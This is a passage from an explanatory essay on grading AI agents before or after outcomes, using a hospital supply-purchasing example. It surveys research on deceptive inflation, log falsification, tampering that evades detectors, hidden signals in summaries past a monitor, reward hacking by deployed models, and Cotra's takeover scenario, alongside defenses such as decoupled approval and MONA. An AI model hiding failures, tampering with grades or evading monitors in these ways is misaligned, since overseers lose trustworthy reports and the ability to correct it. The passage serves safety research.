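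The three measures aren't comparable. On Turtel and colleagues' 1,265 test questions, the small trained model scored 0.190 by combining seven answers, which beat OpenAI's much larger o1 (0.202) but not the betting market (0.151). All of these test forecasts came after the last training question had resolved. Mantic's training questions, by contrast, ran to December 2025, months after the tournament it used as a test, so knowledge of later events may have helped its model.

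Even if nobody can corrupt the outcome, the way training turns it into a reward can distort the forecasts. A common algorithm divides the rewards for each question by their spread, which shrinks the large penalties for rare, confident mistakes. Turtel and colleagues found that with this step, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, the share was 7.9%, though the model sometimes produced gibberish. Ye and colleagues proved that the same step can also distort forecasts on questions with more than two possible answers.

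In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) waited only a day for outcomes before training on them. At 20:00 each evening, their system gave a model 500 questions about the next day. At 20:30 the following evening, it looked up the answers, filled in the rewards and updated the model. Over eight days, three small models generally became more accurate and better calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave came closer to how often the events happened.

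On average, however, the system discarded 35.65% of the questions because it couldn't find answers in time. Websites were slow to report results, or events had been postponed or cancelled. Discarding these questions wastes data and may also bias the rest, since postponed events can differ from those that happen on time. If the hospital's reviewer ignored every order that hadn't arrived by day 180, she would exclude the worst deliveries.

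### When a forecast changes the event

The theory behind these scores assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event, a condition McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example in which the forecaster does influence it. Policymakers impose social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. Otherwise, the outbreak happens. The forecast with the best Brier score is exactly 50%, in which case policymakers don't act and many people fall ill.

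One remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts, one for cases with distancing and one for cases without. Both can be correct, but the usual scoring rules don't guarantee honesty, because people can score only the forecast for the option they choose. Suppose purchases from A go well 80% of the time and purchases from a third firm, C, only 5% of the time. If the agent forecasts both honestly, the hospital buys from A and the agent's expected Brier score is 0.16, where lower is better. If it forecasts that A has no chance, the hospital buys from C, and the honest forecast for C has an expected score of about 0.05, so the agent scores better by steering the hospital to a purchase that will probably go badly. Boeken and colleagues prove that classical scoring rules fail in general here, although they also find rules that work under extra conditions.

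Checking the forecasts against events may not reveal the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasts that shape events can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

During training on replayed events, a model can't influence the outcomes it is graded on, because they have already happened. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that a model trained only on historical data could still choose forecasts for their effects once it is in use and knows it can influence events.

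### Surrogates for the late outcome

Replay is much harder when the outcome depends on the agent's own choice. If the hospital bought gloves from A, it has no record of how B's would have performed. Developers can instead use a surrogate, an earlier measure that stands in for the late outcome, as doctors use cholesterol levels to predict heart disease. A surrogate can be a single measurement or a model that predicts the final result from everything seen so far, but either way the grade is again partly a prediction.

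*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes Spotify's effort to recommend podcasts that people would keep listening to for 60 days, even though a new show has no 60-day record. In simulations using real listening histories for 200 shows, an algorithm that rated shows by whether listeners came back the next day kept making poor recommendations. One that used only full 60-day results did about as badly until those results began to arrive around day 60. A third combined all the daily listening so far, using a statistical model fitted to older shows, and did almost as well as a hypothetical algorithm that had all 60 days of data immediately.

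The simulations also show that waiting for complete results can be useless when they arrive too late to act on. In one version, 60 shows were available at a time, and a new one replaced the oldest every day. A show's first complete results came in just as it was about to disappear. The algorithm that waited for them did no better than the one that used next-day returns. Relative to the best possible recommendations, the algorithm that used all the early evidence lost less than half as much listening as either.

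Spotify then tested the method in a two-month experiment with hundreds of millions of users. The control group received recommendations based on complete 60-day records, with a fixed default for new shows. The new method increased 60-day listening time per recommendation by more than 50% for recently released shows and by more than 10% across all shows. People tried slightly fewer new shows overall, so the better system would have looked worse on an immediate measure.

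This success depended on good historical data. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the fitted assumptions with uninformative ones, the algorithm did about as badly as waiting. A surrogate learned from past data can also fail when the system being trained changes the behaviour that made the surrogate a good predictor.

Long-term satisfaction with a chatbot takes time to measure, so researchers at Meta looked for an immediate signal of it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Among new users, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts in first-day feedback was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter version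 of Llama 3.

In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. It had also learned to say goodbye more often. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye turn after turn. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. This version's helpfulness score fell by 16%. With a third of the weight on hearts, the chatbot received 9.7% more hearts and its helpfulness score fell by 4%, with no repetitive goodbyes. The test counted hearts rather than returning users, so it didn't establish whether either version made users more likely to return.

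The two companies gave their systems different amounts of control over the surrogate. Spotify's system could choose which show to recommend, but it couldn't alter the show or make someone return to it on day five. Meta's chatbot wrote the replies people were reacting to. The hospital's agent would have similar control if the reviewer graded it on punctual deliveries in the first month, since it could begin by ordering only the glove sizes that every supplier keeps in stock.

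## How an AI can shape the outcomes its graders see

The delivery log, invoices and complaints that the hospital's reviewer reads on day 180 were all created after the agent acted. Waiting gives her more evidence, but the agent has six months to affect it.

The hospital wants some of this influence. If the agent chases late shipments, the log improves because the deliveries improve. But the agent could also falsify the log, or send the surgeons' complaints to an inbox that nobody reads. Researchers call it tampering when an AI changes a grade, or the evidence behind it, without doing the task better. An AI might interfere with the software that computes the reward, the data that go into it, or the people who correct it. An agent that can edit the grading software could change an early grade as easily as a late one. Waiting mainly increases the risk to the data, because it gives the agent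 time to influence them before the graders use them.

### Graders who see only part of what happened

An agent can benefit from gaps in the evidence without recording anything false. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out mathematically what RLHF teaches when graders see only part of what an AI did. Scott Emmons, who helped lead the work, said in the AXRP podcast interview *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024) that deception had long been a theoretical worry, and that the paper examines how it might arise in systems people already use.

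In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs software for a user who sees only a log. The assistant can let errors appear in the log or suppress them. If the log contains nothing about a package, the user can't tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failed installation. If she thinks it probably left the system alone, the assistant earns better grades by hiding errors than by showing them.

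The same thing could happen with gloves. Suppose the agent can place an extra order in a quiet month. An order that arrives on time saves the hospital money and earns the agent 1 point. An order that arrives late needs expensive storage and loses the agent 2 points. Half of these orders arrive late, so the agent should not place them. If the log has no entry, the reviewer assumes there was no order.

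| What the agent does | True average value | Average value the reviewer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Places no extra order | 0 | 0 |
| Orders and logs every delivery | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Orders and leaves late deliveries out of the log | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Training on the reviewer's grades would favour placing orders and leaving out the late deliveries. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They define a grader's overestimation error as the amount by which the value she infers exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. An AI shows deceptive inflation if it increases both her average overestimation and the average value she infers, compared with the best possible behaviour. Here the reviewer's average overestimation rises from 0 to 1, because half the orders are late and she overrates each of those by 2 points.

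In the other failure, overjustification, the agent gives up real value to correct a grader's underestimate. Suppose an order arrives on time and is worth 1. The log records only problems, so it is blank, and the reviewer is so wary of blank logs that she grades the order 0.4. If the agent has ward staff photograph every box, this lowers the order's real value to 0.7, but the reviewer can see that all went well and raises her grade to 0.7. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work he did last week, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

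They prove that RLHF produces at least one of these failures under two conditions. First, what happened must fully determine what the grader sees. Second, the behaviour with the best grades must not be truly the best, and the truly best behaviour must not get the best grades. On average, the value a grader infers minus the true value equals her overestimation minus her underestimation. This difference is larger for the behaviour RLHF favours than for the best behaviour, because the favoured behaviour has a higher inferred value and a lower true value. The grader must therefore overestimate it more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification.

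This doesn't depend on when the grading happens. The grader in the model compares complete courses of events, so she already grades after the fact, and her protection depends on how much of the past she can see. The agent also gains by hiding things it didn't cause. If a port strike delays the gloves, the delay lowers the agent's grade even though the agent wasn't responsible. One of the paper's mathematical examples shows that training can favour hiding bad luck and revealing good luck even at a loss.

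Making the human suspicious of blank logs doesn't necessarily help. In one simulation by Lang and colleagues, the human was 90% sure that a blank log meant a failed installation had been hidden. The AI stopped hiding errors, but it openly attempted an installation it should have skipped, because a blank log now looked bad even when nothing had gone wrong. In another simulation, the software logged only errors, and the human was 90% sure that a blank log meant success. The AI learned to skip the installation.

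A developer could try to correct for what graders can't see. When Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm an exact model of what the human would believe on seeing each log, it found the best behaviour in three of four test cases, once by what they consider luck. In the fourth, the grades didn't contain enough information, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI suppressed errors. The algorithm can't learn from any number of these grades that the human minds the suppression. Similarly, as long as gloves arrive on time, the agent can't learn from the reviewer's grades that she objects to a log designed to leave out late deliveries.

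A grader who knew exactly how the AI tends to behave would be right on average, since she would know what a blank log usually means. The reviewer is unlikely to know this about an agent that the developer keeps retraining. The theory also leaves out the most direct kind of deception, in which an AI misreports the outcome. Lang and colleagues give the example of a system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures him that they are growing. An agent that keeps the delivery log can misreport outcomes in the same way.

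### Lengthening the delay to catch tampering

A reviewer who distrusts the log could wait for evidence that is harder to falsify, such as the annual stock count. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, examined the consequences of waiting for such evidence in a 2022 online discussion with the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman.

Christiano imagines a business whose AI writes software. The business can read the code and the AI's explanation of it, or it can run the code, measure the computing power it uses and see what users say in the first hour. He expects the pressure to judge by results to grow as AIs improve, because people will find it harder to judge an AI's decisions before seeing the results. But rewarding good results also rewards software that hides signs of trouble, alters logs or fakes user reports.

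The business may discover some of this later, perhaps because users stop coming back or because it asks them through a separate channel. It will then be tempted to label the incidents as bad behaviour and train against them. Christiano points out that this could teach the AI not to tamper, or only not to tamper in ways that people discover later. The known kinds of incident would disappear in either case.

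A longer delay could teach the agent to hide its tampering better instead of working honestly. Suppose tampering earns the agent 1 point more than honest work if the reviewer misses it and 1 point less if she detects it. With a short delay she detects 30% of it, so tampering gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, and training reinforces it. A longer delay raises detection to 80%, so the average becomes 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and training discourages tampering. But if she still detects a rare, well-hidden variant only 10% of the time, that variant gains 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, and training reinforces it.

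The effect on the agent can be large. Suppose each round of training multiplies the share of each behaviour by *e* to the power of its average gain, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Behaviour | Average gain | Share at the start | Share after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0 | 50% | 47% |
| Ordinary tampering | −0.6 | 49% | 2% |
| Well-hidden tampering | 0.8 | 1% | 51% |

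The reviewer would think the training had succeeded, because the share of purchases in which she detects tampering fell from 39% at the start to 7% after five rounds. But the true rate of tampering rose from 50% to 53%.

The calculation assumes that punishing ordinary tampering doesn't affect how often the agent tampers in hidden ways. But the punishment might also make the agent less inclined to hidden tampering, as the hospital intended. Whether it does depends on how the agent generalises from the cases in which it was caught. The falling detection rate is consistent with both possibilities.

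Under delayed grading, an agent that only learns to avoid detection also acquires a longer-term aim. If the reviewer reads only today's log, the agent can earn a good grade by falsifying it, without caring about anything later. To get a false entry past a review on day 180, the agent has to care about what will be in the invoices and the stockroom by then, and what the surgeons will report. Christiano worries that a developer who wanted help with a short-term task has instead trained a system with long-term goals, which will use its skills to stop people from discovering and correcting its mistakes. He compares this to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples rather than the intended pattern.

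In Christiano's view, the developer doesn't even need to train on the incidents. Suppose 95% of AI systems have short-term goals and tamper whenever they benefit immediately, while 5% have long-term goals and behave well for now. A developer who keeps only the systems that cause no trouble will end up with the 5%. And if developers keep training away every failure they can catch and correct, the remaining failures will be those they can't catch or can't correct.

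Myopic training wouldn't be enough to prevent this. If the agent designs the delivery log in the same step as it chooses the supplier, a grade given on day 180 reinforces a misleading design even with a one-step horizon. This is one reason decoupled approval and MONA, two proposed training methods, have graders judge actions without relying on their outcomes.

### Whether organisations would notice

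Barak and Edelman argued in an essay that AIs with long-term goals would have less of an advantage over people than many researchers fear. They said the distant future is too chaotic for even a very intelligent planner to predict much better than someone using simple rules of thumb. They also argued that most skilled work doesn't require long-term goals. People can judge a piece of software, a bridge design or a scientific paper on its own merits, whereas a company's strategy takes years to evaluate. People could therefore keep the long-term decisions and use AIs with short-term goals for the rest.

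In the discussion, Barak described a company that gives each AI a simple measure to improve, such as how fast a website responds. One AI would write code and another would be rewarded for finding bugs in it. He also questioned whether companies would want to keep training an AI after deploying it, since it would arrive like a consultant with thousands of years of experience. If the company didn't train it further, a grade given after the consequences were known wouldn't change how it behaves. Some companies have since chosen to keep training, including Cursor, which retrains Composer on users' reactions.

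Christiano agreed that companies would probably divide work among AIs judged by short-term measures. But he thought the AI that looks for bugs would lie about them if it could get away with it. He also thought that training on lies discovered later would bring back the long-term goals. He compared managers to people who know nothing about software and must supervise senior engineers who care only about how they look today. The managers could ask the engineers to criticise one another's work, but they would struggle to judge who was right.

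Edelman made a different objection in *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*. He argued that Christiano's mechanism could cause a disaster only if businesses ignored the problem Christiano was describing. Even a superhuman AI would find it hard to hide nearly all its tampering, so people would discover some of the damage and be alarmed. Competition might push companies to judge AIs by results anyway, but only if their leaders believed the tampering wouldn't hurt profits.

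Leo Gao, another participant, replied that researchers had already found models gaming their rewards and that most people had not changed their minds. He expected something like the response to climate change. Edelman thought the comparison failed because nearly all the harm from pollution falls on others, while a company with a misaligned AI suffers the losses itself, much as it would with a dishonest employee. Gao thought much of the harm would fall on society. When a company catches an AI committing accounting fraud, its cheapest option is to train the AI until the fraud stops appearing, without finding out why it happened. He likened this to the overuse of antibiotics, where each decision makes sense to the person making it.

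Christiano accepted that dangerous tampering would almost certainly affect profits. But a company can protect its profits without solving the underlying problem, because a little extra training will often remove any failure common enough to notice. Christiano and Edelman therefore both start with the company noticing the damage, but they disagree about what it does next. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that tampering with short-term measures would become a significant problem under the methods of 2022, and he was sympathetic to the view that things would probably work out.

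Edelman's objection is most convincing when the people who suffer the damage can report it through a channel the AI doesn't control. A surgeon without gloves will call the purchasing office regardless of what the log records. But if the agent steers every contract to a supplier that charges 2% too much, no one in the hospital will notice the loss, and the accounts will not show what the gloves should have cost.

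### A reward button pressed a year later

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, described an extreme form of late grading in a 2025 exchange with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith had argued that people would need good ways to evaluate AIs' work before they could safely hand over research on AI alignment. Byrnes replied that for most other work, people could wait to see the results.

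In his example, a person gives an AI an account containing $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from it. After withdrawing the money, he waits a year while checking for law-breaking and any other "funny business". He alone decides what counts, so the AI should ask in advance if it is unsure. He needs competent lawyers and accountants, and enough time for the police or an angry public to expose whatever they miss, but he doesn't need to understand the AI's business plan.

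This arrangement requires an AI that wants only for the button to be pressed, can pursue a plan for years with no reward along the way, and cannot steal the button or brainwash the person who holds it. Byrnes concedes that this is rather implausible for an AI that can make a billion dollars by itself, and suggests substituting a smaller project, such as creating a successful app. He argues that late grading could make AIs enormously profitable until they became able to take over, which would leave people with no commercial reason to solve the problem of evaluation first. In a related discussion, he cites slavery as evidence that people can profit from others who would gladly kill them if they had the chance.

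Carlsmith argued that training on rewards so far in the future "poses a number of distinctive challenges". The noise and the small number of training rounds are good reasons to agree with him if the AI has to learn by repeated trial and error. Byrnes answers that the same argument would prove that no human could set out to make a billion dollars and succeed. A founder doesn't need to have made a hundred fortunes before, because he can reason about what will work. Byrnes is thinking of future AIs that could reason this way, and they would also be the most able to reason about what an auditor will find.

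Waiting a year helps against some of these strategies. An AI that made its billion by fraud would have to keep deceiving customers, banks and tax authorities for a year after the withdrawal, and it doesn't control their records. But the person has also announced how long he will look. An AI that cares only about the button has no reason to avoid harm that appears in the thirteenth month, and the better it plans, the more precisely it can exploit the deadline.

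Another participant in the related discussion doubted that such grading would be practical, since waiting for people to check every result loses much of the benefit of automating the process. Byrnes suggested that people could press the button sooner if they could undo any training they came to regret. That would correct the AI only for harm that someone eventually discovers, as in Christiano's example.

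### When controlling the grades pays best

Christiano and Byrnes both consider an AI that must work around its graders. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra considers the extreme case, in which an AI becomes able to take control of the grades. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on human feedback across many kinds of tasks. Alex becomes good at long-term planning and learns how its own training works.

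In the laboratory, Alex earns the most reward by doing its tasks well and appearing safe, with occasional deception when it expects graders to fall for it. Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on scientific research. People still reward the copies according to whether things seem to be going well, but understand less and less of what the copies do. Alex can now earn rewards by producing real discoveries and profits, but also by altering records, coercing people, or editing the reward directly and stopping anyone from changing it back. Once Alex can do this reliably, no honest strategy earns as much reward. Waiting longer to grade then no longer protects the graders, because Alex controls the grades.

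If people stop an attempt in time, the easiest response is to give it a large negative reward. Cotra expects this to make Alex more patient and calculating, which would deprive researchers of further warning signs. For example, suppose an agent has ten purchases left and honest work earns 0.6 points on each, or 6 in total. Control of the grades would earn 1 point on each, or 10 in total. If a failed attempt earns nothing, trying has the higher expected reward once the chance of success exceeds 60%. If a failed attempt loses 10 points, that threshold rises to 80%. The penalty deters attempts that are likely to fail, but an agent that expects to become more capable can wait until its chances improve.

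The argument assumes that training produces an AI that cares about reward, or about some other goal that control would serve, and that weighs its options this way. An AI that had learned to find tampering objectionable would not make the calculation. Cotra also assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can and take only basic precautions against a takeover. She adopts these assumptions to show what would happen without special efforts, not because she believes them, and she considers her exact scenario very unlikely. Under those assumptions, and if this kind of training can produce such capable AIs, she thinks a takeover is more likely than not.

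### Tampering by current models

Current models tamper with measures of their work when training rewards it. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet became known for reward hacking, which means earning credit for a task in a way its designers didn't intend. On programming tasks, they sometimes satisfied the tests without solving the problem. Cursor described in 2026 how Composer deliberately issued broken commands, which kept bad evidence out of the grade. Both kinds of behaviour arose in capable models built for real use, so tampering isn't confined to simplified simulations like those of Lang and colleagues.

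Researchers disagree about how lasting the problem is. Byrnes regarded o3's dishonesty as a minor fault in its training that companies would soon correct. He argued that if training can teach a model that correct answers to mathematics problems are good, it can also teach that flagrant lying and cheating are bad. Another participant in the discussion expected the fault to return in more capable models, because work that only looks good would still earn rewards. But he also saw some hope, because a company can't automate research with AIs that write convincing but wrong papers, so it may have to solve the problem before its models can become much more powerful.

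The Composer case somewhat supports Edelman, since the company found the fault itself and had an obvious interest in fixing it. There is also some support for Christiano in the ticket-booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, where filtering out harmful conversations only made the model switch from lying to talking users out of their trips. That model was small and didn't need to plan ahead to make the switch. It learned to get past an immediate check, so the result doesn't show that a later check would give a model long-term goals.

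Christiano thought that developers could probably find out by experiment whether a model had stopped tampering or had only learned to avoid their checks. The hospital could try this on a small scale by giving the agent a few orders in which a late delivery would never appear in the log or the invoices, and having someone at the loading dock write down when the boxes arrived.

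## Grading before the outcome as the alternative

If the hospital never graded purchases from the delivery log, the agent couldn't improve those grades by falsifying the log. The reviewer would grade the choice of supplier on day 0, based on her own forecast of how it would turn out, and training would use that grade whatever happened afterwards. However, a misleading memo can distort her forecast, which is the weakness that grading in hindsight addresses. Some researchers still prefer grading before the outcome because they worry more about agents that interfere with the evidence than about agents that persuade their graders.

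### Asking what a grader would approve of

Christiano proposed such a design in 2014. His essay, which also appears as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, describes an AI called Arthur and its overseer, a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* writes this as choosing the action a that maximises V(a), where V(a) is how good the operator would think a was, upon reflection. A goal-directed agent would instead choose the action it expected to produce the best result, even if Hugh couldn't follow its reasons.

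Hugh doesn't have to rate most actions himself, since Arthur predicts what he would say. The imagined Hugh can therefore have hours to think, powerful computers and many assistants. Even so, Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected milder failures. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly and people soon notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake.

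Christiano also lets the imagined Hugh use hindsight, which requires some care. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to cross a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever choice is actually best and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano suggests that Hugh either reward the choice that was best given what Arthur knew or give ratings that reflect how much is at stake. With ratings of the second kind, such as 1 for a safe crossing, 0.999 for a detour and 0 for a collapse, Arthur takes the detour.

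### Grading one action while taking another

If an AI learns Arthur's predictions from the grades it receives, it may find an action that raises its own grade by interfering with the grading. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tried to remove the benefit of such actions.

The agent could describe each action to a person and wait for a grade before acting. The action then couldn't affect its own grade, but someone would have to be available at every step. Decoupled approval achieves something similar without the wait:

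1. The agent observes the current situation, s.
2. It makes two independent draws from its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it currently chooses each action. One draw, a, is the action it will take. The other, k, is the action it will ask about.
3. It takes action a, which may interfere with the grading.
4. The grader judges k. The agent receives her true approval, δ(s, k), plus a corruption c caused by a.
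5. Training adjusts the probability of k according to the grade received.

Ordinary training uses the same action for a and k. Suppose the hospital's agent can either do honest work or insert into the grading spreadsheet a formula that adds 1 to the next grade. The reviewer's true approval is 0.8 for honest work and 0.2 for inserting the formula. The agent currently does each half the time.

| Action graded | Grade in ordinary training | Decoupled grade after honest work | Decoupled grade after inserting the formula | Decoupled average |
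|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Inserting the formula | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours the formula, while decoupled training favours honest work by 0.6. That margin equals the difference in the reviewer's true approval because the formula raises both averages by the same amount.

The general proof works the same way. The average update is the average of (δ(s, k) + c) × ∇ log π(k | s), where ∇ log π(k | s) is the change to the model's weights that makes k more likely. Since c depends on a, and the agent draws k independently of a, the c term in the average update is the average of c times the average of ∇ log π(k | s). The second average is zero because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so no update can make every action more likely. The corruption therefore disappears from the average update however large it is, although it still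 makes individual updates noisier.

The proof assumes that a corruption adds the same amount to the grade whichever action the grader is judging. This excludes tampering that replaces every grade with the same number, which would leave the AI nothing to learn from. It also excludes what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise their own grades. Persuasion often has this effect, since a memo praising firm B improves the reviewer's opinion of choosing B but not of choosing A.

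Suppose the formula adds 1 only when the reviewer is grading the formula's insertion. If the agent inserts it with probability p, that action's average grade is 0.2 + p, while honest work earns 0.8. Training discourages inserting the formula when p is below 60% and encourages it when p is higher. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can tolerate self-aggrandizing actions that are rare enough, but they left the proof to others.

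The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's grade, so the agent can change the grade by moving a block.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
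| Ordinary, with grades the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure grades disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes even though it had nothing to gain from moving them, so decoupled approval left no clear sign of deliberate tampering. A version using another learning algorithm reached 12%. Much of the improvement came from training the agent only on immediate approval, before decoupling was added. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across a block while gathering apples, but they didn't seek blocks out.

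The penalty for detected tampering failed in the way Christiano feared. The detector caught all tampering by an ordinary agent, but an agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The approval in these experiments came from a neural network trained on the true scores, so they did not test whether an agent can persuade a human grader.

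### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Grading individual steps should also make it harder for a model to reach a good-looking result by deceptive means, because people have to understand a step before they can knowingly reward it. In the 2022 experiments on school mathematics, Uesato and colleagues compared step-by-step feedback with feedback on final answers alone, and found that the two led to similar numbers of wrong answers. But among the problems it answered correctly, the best model trained directly on final answers made a reasoning mistake in 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained on step-by-step feedback. These figures are rough, because the people checking the reasoning often disagreed.

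Grading each step doesn't prevent schemes that span several steps if training also credits each step with the grades that follow. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) grades individual steps and uses a one-step horizon, so training credits each step only with its own grade. Farquhar and colleagues, who presented MONA at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, wanted a method that would work even when people can't tell that an AI is doing something bad.

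Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the expected later rewards to an action's own reward. At step i, MONA instead chooses the action aᵢ that maximises:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The term rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the grader's approval, her estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Without rᴬ, a short-sighted agent might never check a supplier's references, since checking takes time today and helps only later. With rᴬ, the agent earns credit for the check today if the grader can see why it is useful.

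The approval may take a long time to form. Farquhar and colleagues mention using prediction markets and entire research projects to form it. The grade would still be early if the grader didn't look at what had happened since the action.

MONA's main theorem concerns what an agent has an incentive to control. In a diagram of causes and effects, an agent has an incentive to control a variable when a chain of causes runs from the agent's action, through that variable, to a reward that counts towards the action. In ordinary training, all later rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from step i to the end of the task. In MONA, no such chain passes through a later state, so the agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state, rᴵ and rᴬ.

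On day 0, an ordinary agent could gain by choosing a supplier whose records will be easy to falsify on day 40, while a MONA agent could not. But a MONA agent, like an ordinary one, could still gain by persuading the reviewer that the choice will turn out well, because her approval is one of the things it has an incentive to control.

The theorem describes what training rewards. It doesn't guarantee that a MONA agent will never carry out a longer scheme, since each step might happen to earn a good immediate grade. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such schemes. They also warn that a model may have acquired goals elsewhere in training that lead it to game its grades even if MONA doesn't encourage it to.

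### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In the programming experiment, a model wrote tests and then a program to pass them. The difference between the two methods was clear after about 500 training steps. When asked to sort a list, the model with ordinary training wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list.

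The experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, told to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. Ordinary training produced higher grades but worse programs, as measured by separate tests that the model hadn't written. Both the ordinarily trained model and the MONA model tried easy tests during training, but under MONA, the test-writing step got no credit for making the next step easier. MONA would not have prevented a simpler trick, in which the program looks up the expected answer to each test, because that takes only one step.

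In another experiment, an agent on a four-by-four grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent earned 1 point for every box, so it could score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* calculates from the original data that an agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

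Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always cheated, and it unlearned the cheating. This suggests that MONA can remove a scheme as well as keep an agent from discovering one. However, the approval was unusually good because the researchers computed it from a perfect solution to the intended task. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, and longer horizons made cheating more likely. Some intermediate horizons worked well even with large errors, but a developer who couldn't detect the cheating would have trouble finding them.

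### When approval depends on what happened next

In a third experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on each one from its summary alone. It was not supposed to use a certain fact about the applicant, but the researchers had set the final score to reward decisions that used it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey this fact through the tone of its summaries, which a monitor failed to notice. The model did not learn to do this when trained with MONA.

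The researchers then stopped asking a grader whether each summary looked good. They gave the summary to a second model that was no longer learning, let that model make the decision, and used the resulting score as approval for the summary. The model being trained still had a horizon of one step, but it learned to slant its summaries so that the second model would make decisions that scored well.

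This experiment is the paper's most direct evidence about late grading. Putting an action's consequences into its immediate grade restores the causal chain that MONA had cut, and a short horizon can't remove it. The experiment shows that a short horizon won't protect a grader from a faulty measure of results. It doesn't show that every outcome-based grade leads to gaming, because the score itself was wrong in this case.

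Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of constructing approval, in roughly increasing order of dependence on outcomes. The hospital could use any of them to grade the choice of firm B:

| Basis for approval | What the reviewer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, with the grader finishing the task | Asks whether B would help her carry out the purchase herself | Rejects good plans she couldn't carry out |
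| Prediction, with the agent finishing the task | Asks whether choosing B looks useful, given that the agent will manage the contract | Rejects good plans she doesn't understand |
| A stronger predictor's forecast | Consults a prediction market | Traders may foresee a successful trick and give it a high price |
| The result when the grader finishes the task, in a simulation or in reality | Manages the contract herself and sees how it goes | The agent may lead her to complete a scheme without realising it |
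| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulation | Watches a simulated contract | Rewards any trick that works in the simulation |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in reality | Reads the records on day 180 | Gives the same incentives as ordinary training |

The main experiments asked graders to predict how useful an action would be if the agent continued the task, and Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be right in many cases. The loan experiment with the second model illustrates the danger of letting someone other than the agent finish the task. Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulation resembles that experiment, since a simulated customer acts on the chatbot's advice before grading it.

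The idea that safety declines in this order is mostly conjecture. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, from March 2026, began to test it by replacing perfect approval with learned approval. The reward was one model's estimate of the probability that the agent was behaving as intended, minus another model's estimate of the probability that it was cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes.

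That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and the agent could hardly do anything, so it had little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might make it competent, or might teach it to exploit mistakes in the learned approval. The study didn't test approval based on simulated outcomes, so the riskier half of the list remains untested. Its method also needs examples of cheating to learn from, so in a real application someone would have to recognise the cheating first. MONA was meant to make that unnecessary.

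### Persuasion now or tampering later

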